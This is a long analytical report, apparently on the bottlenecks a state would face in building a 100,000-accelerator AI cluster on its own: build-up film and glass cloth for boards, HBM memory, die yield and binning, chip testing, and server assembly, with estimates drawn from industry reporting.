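Nittobo's next large increase in supply should reach the market in mid-2027. *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports a further investment that would bring capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) expects the shortage to last at least through 2027, and Prismark thinks the shortage of Nittobo's cloth will be worse in 2028. By March 2026 the wait for laminate had grown from the usual 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20. According to Toyo Keizai's *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*, Japanese laminate makers were still telling investors in August, nearly three years into the shortage, that a lack of cloth was holding back sales.

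Finished boards come from more companies. Taiwan's Unimicron and Japan's Ibiden and Shinko have about three-quarters of the market, followed by Austria's AT&S and Taiwan's Nan Ya PCB. Most of their capacity is already committed. Wang reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals* (2026) that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have reserved ABF capacity through 2028 and want suppliers to start planning for 2029 and 2030. AT&S's chief executive says in trend.at's *AT&S profitiert vom KI-Boom und meldet Rekordumsatz* (2026) that customers help pay for new capacity in advance and usually commit for five years. He says older boards sold for about $8 and those for AI chips sell for up to $200. Palliser reports that lead times have doubled, and most of that increase must be queue time.

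### How much one cluster needs

By the table's figures, 100,000 accelerators with Blackwell-sized boards need about 10,500 square meters of film. Ajinomoto makes that much in about four hours. Assuming the film is 30 micrometers thick and 1.6 times as dense as water, it weighs half a tonne.

That estimate may be too low. By the same arithmetic, all 3.2 million Blackwell packages that Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025 used about five days of Ajinomoto's film output, but Palliser estimates that AI servers made up 29% of the company's film sales in fiscal 2025. Some of the difference must come from the other chips in those servers, other companies' accelerators, film trimmed off as waste, and higher prices for better grades. If the whole difference came from an error in the table, the cluster would need about twenty times as much film as estimated, which is still only three days of Ajinomoto's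 output.

Goldman's 42% gap is therefore weak evidence that a first cluster would run short of boards. Even in that forecast, makers would supply 58 boards for every 100 customers wanted, and if their expansions go ahead, they will make more boards than they do now. A government with board plants on its territory needs only a small part of their output, and it can put its own order first.

The state couldn't use boards already made for PC or server chips, because the wiring on each board fits only one processor, but it could switch the production lines to boards for AI chips. Allowing for area and number of layers, and assuming 80% yield, 100,000 Blackwell-sized boards would take about as much line capacity as 660,000 PC boards. The world makes over 200 million PCs a year, so this is little more than a day of world production. A state with a twentieth of the world's PC-board capacity would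 need about three and a half weeks. Lines built for small boards might have much lower yields on large ones, and at 20% yield the job would take about three months. Server-processor boards are closer in size to Blackwell boards, so a state that had been making server chips would be better placed than one that had made only phone chips.

Engineers also have to qualify the new board. Palliser says that customers qualify ABF separately for each process, which takes time, but doesn't say how many months. If the film stays the same and the wiring pattern is new, a reasonable guess is two trial runs of about six weeks each. Changing the film would take longer, because engineers would have to readjust the laser, the surface treatment and the plating. Ajinomoto also tailors its film to each customer, so even a good substitute may not behave the same way on the production line.

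China has already done some of this work. Huazheng New Material's CBF is the most advanced of three Chinese films that Tom's Hardware describes. Chinese media say it has passed reliability tests in Huawei's Ascend AI systems, and two Chinese board makers are now validating it. Huazheng's first line makes 3 million square meters a year and is reportedly running at full capacity, with a second line due at the end of 2026. The first line could make enough film for 100,000 accelerators in less than two days, or in under a month if the table's figure is twenty times too low. The Tom's Hardware article also puts China's self-sufficiency in build-up film below 5%, which seems inconsistent with Huazheng's output. If 3 million square meters were 5% of Chinese demand, China would need 60 million a year, two and a half times Ajinomoto's total output. Either the output figure is inflated, much of the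 film goes into other products, or the 5% is out of date.

Substitute films may limit how dense a board can be. Shenzhen Newface has qualified its NBF film for boards with fewer than nine build-up layers. That would be enough for Blackwell's 14 layers if the limit applies to each side of the board, but if it applies to the total, the film wouldn't be enough even for the PC processor in the table. Palliser says that rival films can't handle wiring finer than 5 micrometers, but current boards don't need wiring that fine. Nan Ya PCB's target for early 2027 is lines 6 micrometers wide with 7-micrometer gaps, and the finest wiring in a CoWoS package is in the interposer. An accelerator with an older, smaller layout could probably use a less capable film, though yield would be somewhat lower.

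The situation for glass cloth is similar. If a core contains ten sheets of cloth (also a guess), 100,000 Blackwell-sized boards need about 7,500 square meters. That is under a tenth of the capacity Prismark gives for Grace Fabric Technology, one of two Chinese makers on its list. Nittobo's rivals make worse cloth, according to an industry source quoted by ZDNet Korea, so more boards would warp, which again favors a smaller package.

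In August 2026 a Chinese outlet reported that Ajinomoto had told mainland customers it would supply 30% less build-up film. The report is unconfirmed, and even a 30% cut would leave far more film than one cluster needs. A complete embargo would be more serious, especially for a state without its own film maker. A state with packaging lines but no board plant would be even worse off, because it would have to set up the whole plating and lamination sequence before it could use any film.

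## The case that high-bandwidth memory sets the pace

A withdrawing state might have its own packaging lines and board plants, but it can't make memory in a logic factory. The DRAM in HBM stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, so making it takes different processes and tools from making processors. By Akimitsu's count, three companies make essentially all of the world's HBM: SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States). If none of them will sell to the state, it will have to put its logic dies into storage.

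*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), examines a similar scenario, in which TSMC moves some of its 3 nm wafers from phone processors to accelerators. A quarter of the 2026 phone wafers, about 109,000, would be enough for 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, but the buyers would then quickly have to find more HBM. Each Rubin carries 288 GB, 50% more than Blackwell's 192 GB, so those accelerators would need about 200 million GB. That is about 5% of the 30 billion gigabits of HBM that TrendForce, on its DRAMeXchange site, forecasts the industry will ship in 2026. Epoch AI's finding that HBM and CoWoS together limited accelerator output in 2025 also suggests that memory would be a constraint.

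### How manufacturers build a stack

Manufacture starts with DRAM wafers. In SK hynix's process, which ServeTheHome outlines, technicians first make through-silicon vias to carry power and data up the stack, then add the metal wiring and form solder-tipped copper bumps on the front of the wafer. They then glue the wafer to a temporary carrier, grind the back until the vias show, add contacts there, and saw the wafer into dies. In *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021), a laboratory study of how to inspect such stacks, engineers ground the dies to 50 micrometers thick and spaced the bumps 40 micrometers apart. The top die needs no vias and stays thicker to survive handling.

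The makers differ in how they stack the dies. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and bond each one in turn with heat and pressure (thermocompression bonding). SK hynix melts the joints together in an oven, then fills the gaps with resin in one step. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, describes SK hynix's method as far more productive and better at removing heat. ServeTheHome reverses the ranking on both points, probably by mistake, since TrendForce also reports that SK hynix's resin conducts heat about twice as well as the film.

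The base die sits at the bottom of the stack and passes data between the memory and the processor. A logic factory can make this part. For HBM4, the newest generation, TSMC offers base dies on its 12 nm and 5 nm processes, according to Wccftech's *Samsung & SK hynix Eye 1c DRAM As The Choice For HBM4*. Samsung (2026) uses its own 4 nm process. The state would still need 8 to 16 DRAM dies to stack on each base die.

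Testers then check the finished stack. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "The Secret to Being No.1 in HBM is Know-how"*, an SK hynix vice president says that one defect in the DRAM can ruin a $70,000 accelerator system.

All of this takes more than two quarters from the start of the DRAM wafer to the finished package, according to TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024). That is 1.5 to 2 months longer than for DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers. The makers don't seem to publish times for the separate stages, so any split is rough. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* gives a rule of thumb that making a chip takes a quarter. If the DRAM wafer takes that long, then the extra 1.5 to 2 months go to the vias, thinning and stacking, and the remaining month or so goes to testing, sawing and waiting between steps.

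Suppose a state starts its DRAM and logic wafers on the same day, and each kind takes a quarter. The logic dies are ready for packaging within four weeks of the first finished wafers, but the memory isn't ready until week 13. With eight weeks for packaging and testing, the first accelerator ships in week 21 instead of about week 10. Starting the memory a quarter earlier would remove the delay, as would having an HBM line already running.

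### Why HBM uses so many wafers

Each bit of HBM takes about as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to reach nearly four with HBM4.

HBM needs more silicon per bit partly because the vias take up space on the die. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix products, a DDR4 die that holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter and an HBM3 die that holds 0.16, so the same data needs 1.85 times as much silicon. HBM yields are also lower. I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) put them at 50 to 60%. Assuming ordinary DRAM yields 90%, HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per usable bit (1.85 × 0.90 / 0.55). TrendForce gave a smaller difference in die size in 2024, 35 to 45% on the same process, which would lower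 the ratio to about 2.3.

Building 100,000 accelerators with 192 GB of memory each takes about 25,000 DRAM wafers at HBM3's density and a 55% yield. It takes only about 5,000 logic wafers, assuming two dies per accelerator and 42 good dies per wafer. A state could therefore have enough logic wafers for a cluster but only a fifth of the memory wafers it needed. Samsung planned to reach 250,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce, and at that rate it could start 25,000 in three days. A pilot line of 2,000 wafers a month would take over a year, while a packaging line of the same size would take five months.

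Stacking causes further losses because one bad joint between dies can ruin the whole stack. If each die bonds successfully with probability p, a stack of n DRAM dies on a base die survives with probability pⁿ.

| Yield per bonded die | 8 DRAM dies | 12 DRAM dies | 16 DRAM dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

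Patel and colleagues use the same formula, but their figure of 87% for twelve dies at 99% is slightly lower than the formula gives. They add that real yields fall faster than this, because a small tilt that does no harm at the fourth die can be too much by the twelfth. An experienced maker loses little by going from eight dies to twelve. A new operator at 95% would lose almost half its twelve-die stacks, so it would do better to start with eight.

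In their view, though, the bigger yield problem arises on the wafer, before stacking. The vias have to deliver enough power to every die in the stack, and each company's via layout is a trade secret. A state that copied the machines would still have to work out its own layout.

### The shortage of 2026

Micron sold its entire 2026 supply of HBM before the year began. By October 2026 customers had contracted for most of its 2027 supply at much higher prices, and Micron expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺* (2026). Later that month SK hynix forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030. Long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Counting orders still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM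 practically sold out until 2029, according to Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle : la crise de la RAM va durer*.

Memory makers benefit from such forecasts, but Micron's customers have backed them with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will rise 400% from 2024 to the end of 2026. Investors seem less sure that the shortage will last. SK hynix's shares fell by about half from their mid-2026 peak, partly on fears that AI spending would slow.

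HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. In early 2026, a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of DDR5 server modules, according to TrendForce calculations reported in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. Makers therefore had little reason to switch more wafers to HBM, but a government that controlled a memory factory could order the switch. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. However, it takes three wafers of HBM to provide as much memory as one wafer of ordinary DRAM. If the makers had the tools to add vias and stack the dies, the freed wafers would supply about a quarter of the year's HBM demand, enough for sixty clusters of 100,000 Blackwell-sized accelerators.

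One such cluster needs only about two days of the world's 2026 HBM output. As with packaging, the shortage would cause little delay for a state that controlled a large HBM factory. A state without one would face a serious obstacle, because suppliers have contracts that run to 2029 and would have to break one to supply it.

The industry was also moving from one generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM3E, to the next, HBM4. Samsung announced its first commercial HBM4 shipments in early 2026, and Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in March, according to S&P Global (2026). SK hynix expected its HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E, and Nvidia wants each connection to carry about 11 gigabits per second. Chiam and colleagues report that makers struggle to reach that speed at acceptable yields, and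 that Micron is behind its rivals. S&P Global reports Micron as saying that its yields are improving faster than expected. A withdrawing state could avoid this problem by running the connections more slowly and using stacks that Nvidia would reject.

### Converting an ordinary DRAM line

A state with an ordinary DRAM factory lacks the tools for the steps specific to HBM. Patel and colleagues list etchers to cut the vias, deposition and plating tools to fill them, and grinders and temporary bonders for thinning. The factory also needs machines to stack the dies and more equipment for making bumps, which go on both sides of most HBM wafers. Patel and colleagues call the via tools the main bottleneck in converting a factory to HBM. Similar tools make silicon interposers, so a state with its own CoWoS line would have some of them, but it would need them for interposers at the same time.

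The factory also needs a new die, because an ordinary DRAM die has no vias and far too few data connections. TechInsights' rule of thumb allows three years to design a chip. A company that already sells HBM can skip this step, but a newcomer would have to start long before the withdrawal.

Experienced makers convert lines quickly. Samsung planned a 50% increase in HBM capacity for 2026, which means adding about 7,000 wafers of monthly capacity each month. One month of conversion at that pace would create a line able to make a cluster's 25,000 wafers in three and a half months. Micron had a slower start. It hadn't used through-silicon vias up to the HBM2 generation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. In early 2024, TrendForce put Micron's HBM capacity at 20,000 wafers a month, half of what many brokers had predicted for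 the end of that year.

None of this gives the time to convert a single line, but we can estimate it from the assumptions used earlier for a packaging line. Suppose a DRAM maker with a finished HBM design orders its tools on the day the state has its first logic wafers. On those assumptions, the tools are running in month 11. If the maker then starts fresh DRAM wafers, the first stacks are ready around month 17. If it has part-finished wafers waiting at the via step, perhaps three months of work remain, and the first stacks are ready around month 14. The packaging line would already be running by then, so a state that had to build both lines would be waiting for memory.

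The state would also have to keep the tools running. SK hynix relied almost entirely on one company, Hanmi, for its bonders until late 2024, when it ordered some from a competitor. In April 2025 Hanmi pulled its service engineers out of SK hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues judge that without them SK hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. The competitor's machines hadn't arrived, and a batch from a third supplier didn't work for twelve-die stacks. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. A withdrawing state with foreign tool suppliers probably couldn't get the engineers back so easily.

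A state with no DRAM factory could not build one in time to supply its first cluster. Micron's second factory in Idaho was due to begin construction in 2026 and to operate by the end of 2028, and Micron says new factories usually need several more quarters to ramp up production. Such a state would therefore have to import its memory, stockpile it or do without HBM.

### How long customers take to qualify HBM

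Before a chip designer buys a new HBM product in volume, it tests samples with its own accelerators. TrendForce estimated in 2023 that this takes two quarters, according to I-Connect007's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA's HBM3e Verification by 1Q24*. Later products have taken about as long or longer. SK hynix sent out HBM3E samples in August 2023 and began mass production seven months later, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples, testing will take longer than HBM3E*. It shipped twelve-layer HBM4 samples in March 2025, according to a company release on TechPowerUp, but in January 2026 TrendForce (2026) was still discussing which supplier would qualify first. Some of that ten-month wait was due to Nvidia revising Rubin's schedule, which gave suppliers more time to adjust their products.

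Qualification happens once per product, so a state that used proven stacks with a proven memory interface could skip most of it. With a new stack, it could package accelerators before the tests finished, at the risk of losing them if the tests revealed a fault. Undetected weak stacks would cause trouble later. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centers.

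### Older memory, fewer stacks, or no HBM

A state short of HBM could build its accelerators with slower memory, and the loss in training speed would depend on the kind of work. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, at two bytes per number. That is n/3 operations per byte, or about 2,700 for n = 8,192. An Nvidia H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so large multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training, would run at nearly full speed even with much slower memory.

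Other steps, such as updating the model's weights, need only a few operations per byte, so they slow down in proportion when memory bandwidth falls. Generating text slows in the same way, because the accelerator has to read the model's weights again for each new token, or word fragment. Patel and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts, requires generating a lot of text.

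For a rough comparison, let m be the share of an H100's time spent on memory-limited work. The number of other accelerators needed to replace one H100 is (1 − m) times the ratio of arithmetic speeds plus m times the ratio of bandwidths. The table uses the manufacturers' published peak figures. The values of m are guesses, 20% for ordinary training on text and 80% for reinforcement learning with a lot of generation.

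| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth, TB/s | Trillion operations/s | Needed per H100, m = 20% | Needed per H100, m = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | HBM3 | 3.35 | 989 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 (PCIe) | HBM2E | 2.0 | 756 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia A100 | HBM2E | 2.0 | 312 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia L40S | GDDR6 | 0.86 | 362 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Meta MTIA v2 | LPDDR5 | 0.205 | 177 | 7.7 | 14 |

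Older HBM slows ordinary training surprisingly little. One stack of HBM3 delivers 819 GB per second, according to SK hynix, against 1,250 for Samsung's HBM3E in TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025). Going back from HBM3E to HBM3 loses 34% of the bandwidth, which lengthens training by about 11% if m is 20% and by 42% if m is 80%. The Component Club's *Samsung HBM4 Ships At 11.7Gbps And 3.3TB/s Per Stack* (2026) puts HBM4's bandwidth at up to 2.7 times that of HBM3E. By the same formula, going back from HBM4 to HBM3E would make training take about a third longer if m is 20% and well over twice as long if m is 80%. But older HBM has vias and stacked dies too, and the same three companies dominate it. It helps a state that has an older production line or a store of old stacks, but a state with neither would only find the stacks somewhat easier to learn to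 build.

Using fewer stacks per accelerator looks better. Suppose an accelerator designed for eight stacks gets four. Its bandwidth halves, but the same supply of memory equips twice as many accelerators. If m is 20%, each accelerator runs at 83% of its former speed, so the cluster is 67% faster than one with half as many fully equipped accelerators. If m is 80%, it is still 11% faster. Each accelerator also has half the memory capacity, so engineers may have to discard intermediate results and recompute them, which adds about a third to the arithmetic and would cut the 67% gain to about 25%. The state would also have to package, power and connect twice as many accelerators, so this option suits a state that is short only of memory.

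GDDR, the memory on graphics cards, needs no vias, stacking or interposer. Patel and colleagues call designs without HBM sub-optimal, and the L40S, which uses GDDR, has only about a quarter of the H100's bandwidth. But it also computes much more slowly, so it needs less bandwidth, and about three could replace one H100 in ordinary training. A state could match 100,000 H100s with roughly 300,000 such accelerators, or 370,000 for generation-heavy work. The actual numbers would be higher, because the L40S has less memory and lacks the fast direct links that join H100s. Still, a state with idle phone-processor factories has logic wafers to spare, and this design would let it use them without waiting for HBM or CoWoS.

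LPDDR, the memory in phones, is a last-resort substitute for high-bandwidth memory. Meta's MTIA v2 accelerator uses it, but Meta designed that chip to run recommendation models, not to train large language models. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take about 770,000 MTIA v2s, even at 20% utilization. At 128 GB each, they would need as much memory as 8 million phones with 12 GB each. That memory might be easy to find, because a state that had stopped making phone processors would have phone memory left over.

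## The case that testing and yield set the pace

A state with enough memory and packaging lines still has to test its dies to find out which ones work. The first wafers from a converted factory may hold few working dies, and a large accelerator takes much longer to test than a phone processor. Testing machines would then limit output, and the bonders that assemble packages would sit idle.

Companies are paying for more test capacity. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese chip-testing contractor, raised its 2026 investment budget from NT$39.4 billion to NT$50 billion (about $1.7 billion), according to 理財周刊's *京元電子到處砸錢，還要赴美設廠，到底看到多少AI訂單？* (2026). It also plans an American plant costing up to $1.4 billion. Nvidia is helping to pay for that plant, the first time it has done so for a Taiwanese chip supplier, according to 聯合新聞網's *三原因...京元電獲AI一哥青睞*.

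### How many dies on a wafer work

Fabrication leaves small defects scattered over a wafer, and one defect can ruin a die. The Poisson formula, which also gave the substrate yields, estimates the share of fault-free dies as e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. An 8 cm² die, about the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, has a 45% chance of being fault-free at 0.1 defects per cm² but only a 9% chance at 0.3.

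A phone processor has roughly an eighth of the accelerator's area, so a much larger share of phone processors is fault-free on the same line. At 0.1 defects per cm², 90% are fault-free, and at 0.3, 74% are. The accelerator yield is the phone yield raised to the eighth power, so a line that was mediocre at making phone processors could be terrible at making accelerators.

The formula is somewhat too pessimistic because real defects cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. A common correction, assuming moderate clustering, raises the estimated yield from 9% to about 21%. A new design may also have spots that print badly, and some design faults force the factory to make new masks. But defect density depends mainly on the process and the machines, and the state keeps both. A factory that has made phone processors for years should start near its old defect density.

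### Using dies with faults

Manufacturers can use dies with some faults. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 die has 144 arithmetic units, but the main version of the product uses 132, so a die can have up to 12 faulty units and still sell at full price. The PCIe version uses 114. Nvidia also leaves two of the die's 12 memory controllers and a sixth of its cache switched off.

To see how much this binning helps, suppose the arithmetic units cover 70% (a guess) of an 8 cm² die, each defect there disables one unit, and any defect elsewhere ruins the die. The table shows how many wafers a state would need for 100,000 accelerators with two logic dies each, at 60 dies per wafer and before packaging losses.

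| Defects per cm² | Fault-free dies | Wafers needed | Dies with at most 12 faulty units | Wafers needed with binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 7,400 | 79% | 4,200 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 37,000 | 49% | 6,800 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 180,000 | 30% | 11,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 9.9 million | 9% | 37,000 |

At 0.3 defects per cm², binning gives the state over five times as many usable dies. If it had switched 20,000 wafers a month to accelerators, it would have enough dies for the cluster in about ten days. Poor yield would be a serious problem only for a state with a small factory or a very high defect rate. At 1,000 wafers a month and one defect per cm², getting enough dies for the same cluster would take three years.

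A state in a hurry would accept worse chips than Nvidia sells. Allowing 30 faulty units per die instead of 12 adds almost no usable dies in this model, because few dies have more than 12. To gain many more, the state would have to tolerate faults in the 30% of the die area that the model treats as essential. If it could do so in half of that area, for example by switching off more memory controllers and attaching fewer memory stacks, the yield at 0.3 defects per cm² would rise from 49% to 70%. It could also run slow or power-hungry chips at a lower speed.

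Accepting chips with fewer working units would slow the cluster. In a large training job the accelerators regularly wait for each other, so one with 114 working units would slow down thousands with 132. To limit this, operators would have to group similar chips in the same job or give weaker chips less work.

### The tests, and what happens without them

*Burn-In at an Inflection Point*, a conference talk (Israni, 2026), outlines how makers of high-performance chips have added tests. In 2000 they probed the wafer and tested the finished package. By 2015 they had added a system-level test, and by 2020 they were also putting production chips through burn-in. Companies rarely publish how long each test takes, so most of the times below are guesses.

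Wafer probe finds dies with short circuits, broken wiring or too many dead units, and records which units to switch off. *Three new effective ways for AI Chip testing* (Yu, 2026) reports that large testers handle only one wafer or one carrier of chips at a time. If each die takes five minutes, a wafer of 60 dies takes five hours. Fifty testers, each running 80% of the time, would need about five weeks to test the 6,800 wafers above, though they could start as soon as the first wafers arrived.

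Skipping wafer probe would be a bad mistake. Suppose 49% of logic dies are usable, 99% of memory stacks are good, and assembly succeeds 95% of the time. If the state packaged its logic dies without testing them first, only 21% of the packages would work, and it would use 38 memory stacks for each working accelerator. If 99% of the logic dies it packaged were good, it would use about nine. Memory is probably scarcer than logic dies or testers, so the state should use tester time to save memory.

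Probing alone doesn't guarantee a known-good die, because the probes can't easily power a large die at full load or carry away its heat. Burn-in of the whole wafer before packaging catches some of the weak dies that pass probing. Israni says burn-in reveals weak vias and circuits whose behavior drifts under stress.

Power limits how fast wafers can be burned in. In Israni's example, a wafer holds 80 dies that each draw 350 W for two hours, for a total of 28 kW. Current equipment can handle about 3.5 kW per wafer, so operators have to stress ten dies at a time, and the wafer takes 16 hours instead of two. Israni also suggests running 40 dies at once with only a quarter of each die active, in two passes. This takes four hours only because three-quarters of each die is never stressed. Giving every part its full two hours would take 16 hours again, because the total energy is the same.

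Known-good dies are valuable because the yields of a package's parts multiply. A package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks works only if all ten parts do. If 99% of the parts that pass their tests actually work, and assembly succeeds 95% of the time, then 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95, or 86%, of the packages work. At 97% per part, only 70% do. Israni puts the loss from a failed module at $20,000 to $40,000, but a withdrawing state would probably care more about losing the eight memory stacks than the money.

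Final test comes after packaging. It catches broken solder joints and dies damaged in assembly, and measures the speed and power of each chip for binning. Israni mentions a program of 45 tests that runs in under 40 minutes. If a final test is similar, a state could cut it to a few minutes by checking only that the chip starts, reaches its memory and multiplies matrices correctly. The shorter test would miss rare faults, and the state would have to set chip speeds cautiously.

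Burn-in of the finished package, which screens out early failures, takes hours and is harder for large accelerators than for phone processors. Israni says that temperatures inside a package drawing over 1 kW can differ by more than 50°C, so equipment with a single temperature setting stresses some parts too much and others too little. Skipping burn-in would be a natural way to save time. Israni's account of the industry's history suggests that companies shipped high-performance chips for years without routinely doing it, although those chips drew much less power.

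System-level test runs real software on the chip at full heat and with realistic power delivery. According to Wing VC's *The Chip Testing Bottleneck*, an investor's analysis, this finds faults that an ordinary tester's scripted patterns miss, but it takes longer per chip. A state could skip it in the factory and test the chips in the servers instead.

### How much longer newer accelerators take to test

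In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Its report on testing and packaging prices cites TrendForce, which cites supply-chain sources and local media. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* traces the price report to Taiwan's *China Times* but gives no test times.

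The Blackwell figure is older than that. Shilov, in *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper*, attributes it to Doug Lefever, chief executive of the Japanese tester maker Advantest, citing the *Financial Times*. Lefever said that each unit goes through dozens of tests on different tools before shipping. He is well placed to know, but his company also sells more testers if customers believe that tests are getting longer.

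The "seven times" figure for Rubin has no clear baseline. Analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 expect Rubin to take more than 50% longer than Blackwell, which would be at least 4.5 to 6 times as long as Hopper. Seven times is therefore plausible if the baseline is Hopper. Seven times Blackwell would be 21 to 28 times Hopper, far above the analysts' estimate.

Comparing whole accelerators also exaggerates the testing burden. Blackwell has two dies with 104 billion transistors each, while Hopper has one with 80 billion. By Nvidia's published figures, Blackwell does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as Hopper in a common 16-bit format, so testing per unit of computing power is only 1.3 to 1.8 times as high. A state could avoid even this increase by making a simpler accelerator. According to Advantest (2025), Nvidia has chosen a system for Blackwell production that uses machine learning to adapt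 the tests. This should save some time.

### How many testers a cluster needs

None of these reports gives the test time in hours. If a Hopper accelerator needs one hour on a large tester for all its tests except burn-in and system-level test, Blackwell would need up to four hours and Rubin seven. At 5,000 accelerators a week, with testers running 80% of the time, the state would need 37 testers for Hopper, 150 for Blackwell or 260 for Rubin.

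If manufacturers build 10,000 large testers a year, which is also a guess, 260 testers are less than ten days of production. If the one-hour guess is five times too low, a state would need 1,300 testers, or nearly seven weeks of production, which would be much harder to obtain quickly.

The state should already have testers from its phone business. If it made 100 million phone processors a year and each took a minute of tester time, it would have about 240 machines. To test accelerators, they would need bigger power supplies, better cooling, a new test program, new sockets and a new probe card, which touches the die and has to match its layout. Engineers can order the parts and start writing the test program once the design is final, well before the first wafers. But they can't finish debugging the program without real dies, and an early version may reject good dies or pass bad ones.

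High-power burn-in equipment may be harder to find than testers. KYEC builds its own burn-in ovens and has them ready for Rubin, while some competitors are still developing theirs, according to 聯合新聞網's *京元電 AI布局傳捷報*. Demand is also spreading beyond Nvidia. 聯合新聞網's *京元電盤中放量攻漲停！Burn-in 優勢潛力十足* cites analysts who expect designers of custom AI chips to add burn-in and system-level tests, which would double the total test time of those chips.

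Delivery times for testers are less certain. Tom's Hardware reports eight months for chipmaking equipment in general. If testers take equally long, a state that orders them with its packaging tools would get both at about the same time, so testing would add little to the wait. Testers would set the pace for a state that had packaging and memory but had always sent its chips abroad for testing. Even that state could start with a few machines, but 20 testers would take almost three years to test 100,000 Blackwells at four hours each.

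The commercial evidence for a tester shortage is mixed. 聯合新聞網's *封測雙雄 大啖AI成長商機* describes KYEC as running at full capacity in 2026. But 三立新聞網's *HBM吃緊亂大局！「這封測大廠」Q4獲利遭下修 目標價慘砍30元* reports that in November analysts cut their profit forecast for the company because they expected an HBM shortage to reduce the number of chips it tested in the fourth quarter. If they were right, memory supply rather than tester capacity was limiting KYEC's output that quarter. Epoch AI also names memory and packaging as the main limits on production in 2025, but it didn't estimate test capacity, so its study can't rule out testing as a limit.

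### Finding the faults in the cluster instead

A state short of testers could install accelerators without testing them and see which ones fail. The usual objection is that repairs in a data center are expensive and waste computing time, which is why KYEC's customers pay for burn-in. An accelerator that computes incorrectly may also corrupt a job's results before anyone notices.

How much this matters depends on which test the state skips. Wafer probe has to stay in the factory because it keeps bad dies from being packaged with memory. After packaging, a faulty die wastes the attached memory whether the fault is found in the factory or in the cluster, so the state can move burn-in and system-level test to the cluster without wasting more memory.

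A short final test should stay too. If 86% of packages work and workers install them untested, eight to a server, only 30% of the servers will have eight working accelerators. If a few minutes of testing removes enough dead packages that 98% of the rest work, 85% of the servers will work right away.

Burn-in takes longer in a server, because the chips run at normal temperature and voltage. If factory burn-in speeds up aging a hundredfold (another guess), two hours in an oven equals about eight days of ordinary running. But all the servers can run at the same time, and the first ones can start while workers install the rest. If 3% of the accelerators fail, 3,000 need replacing. Twenty crews that each replace ten a day would need 15 days, and much of that work would overlap with installation.

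This only works if the building has power. Otherwise, the finished accelerators have to wait in storage anyway, and the state can use that time to test them properly in the factory.

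## The case that server assembly and networking set the pace

By August 2025, Nvidia's suppliers had been shipping its first 72-GPU racks for nearly five months, but nobody had done a large training run on them. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) attributes this to immature software and unreliable hardware. The accelerators in those racks had already been packaged and tested, and some of the world's most experienced operators had the racks. A withdrawing state with a large stock of working accelerators might likewise need months to turn them into a cluster that could train a model.

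### From accelerators to racks

In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, each circuit board holds two accelerators, an ordinary processor, and voltage regulators that lower the supply to about one volt. Each tray holds two boards. Workers fit metal cold plates over the hot chips, attach coolant hoses, and plug in network cards, drives and cables.

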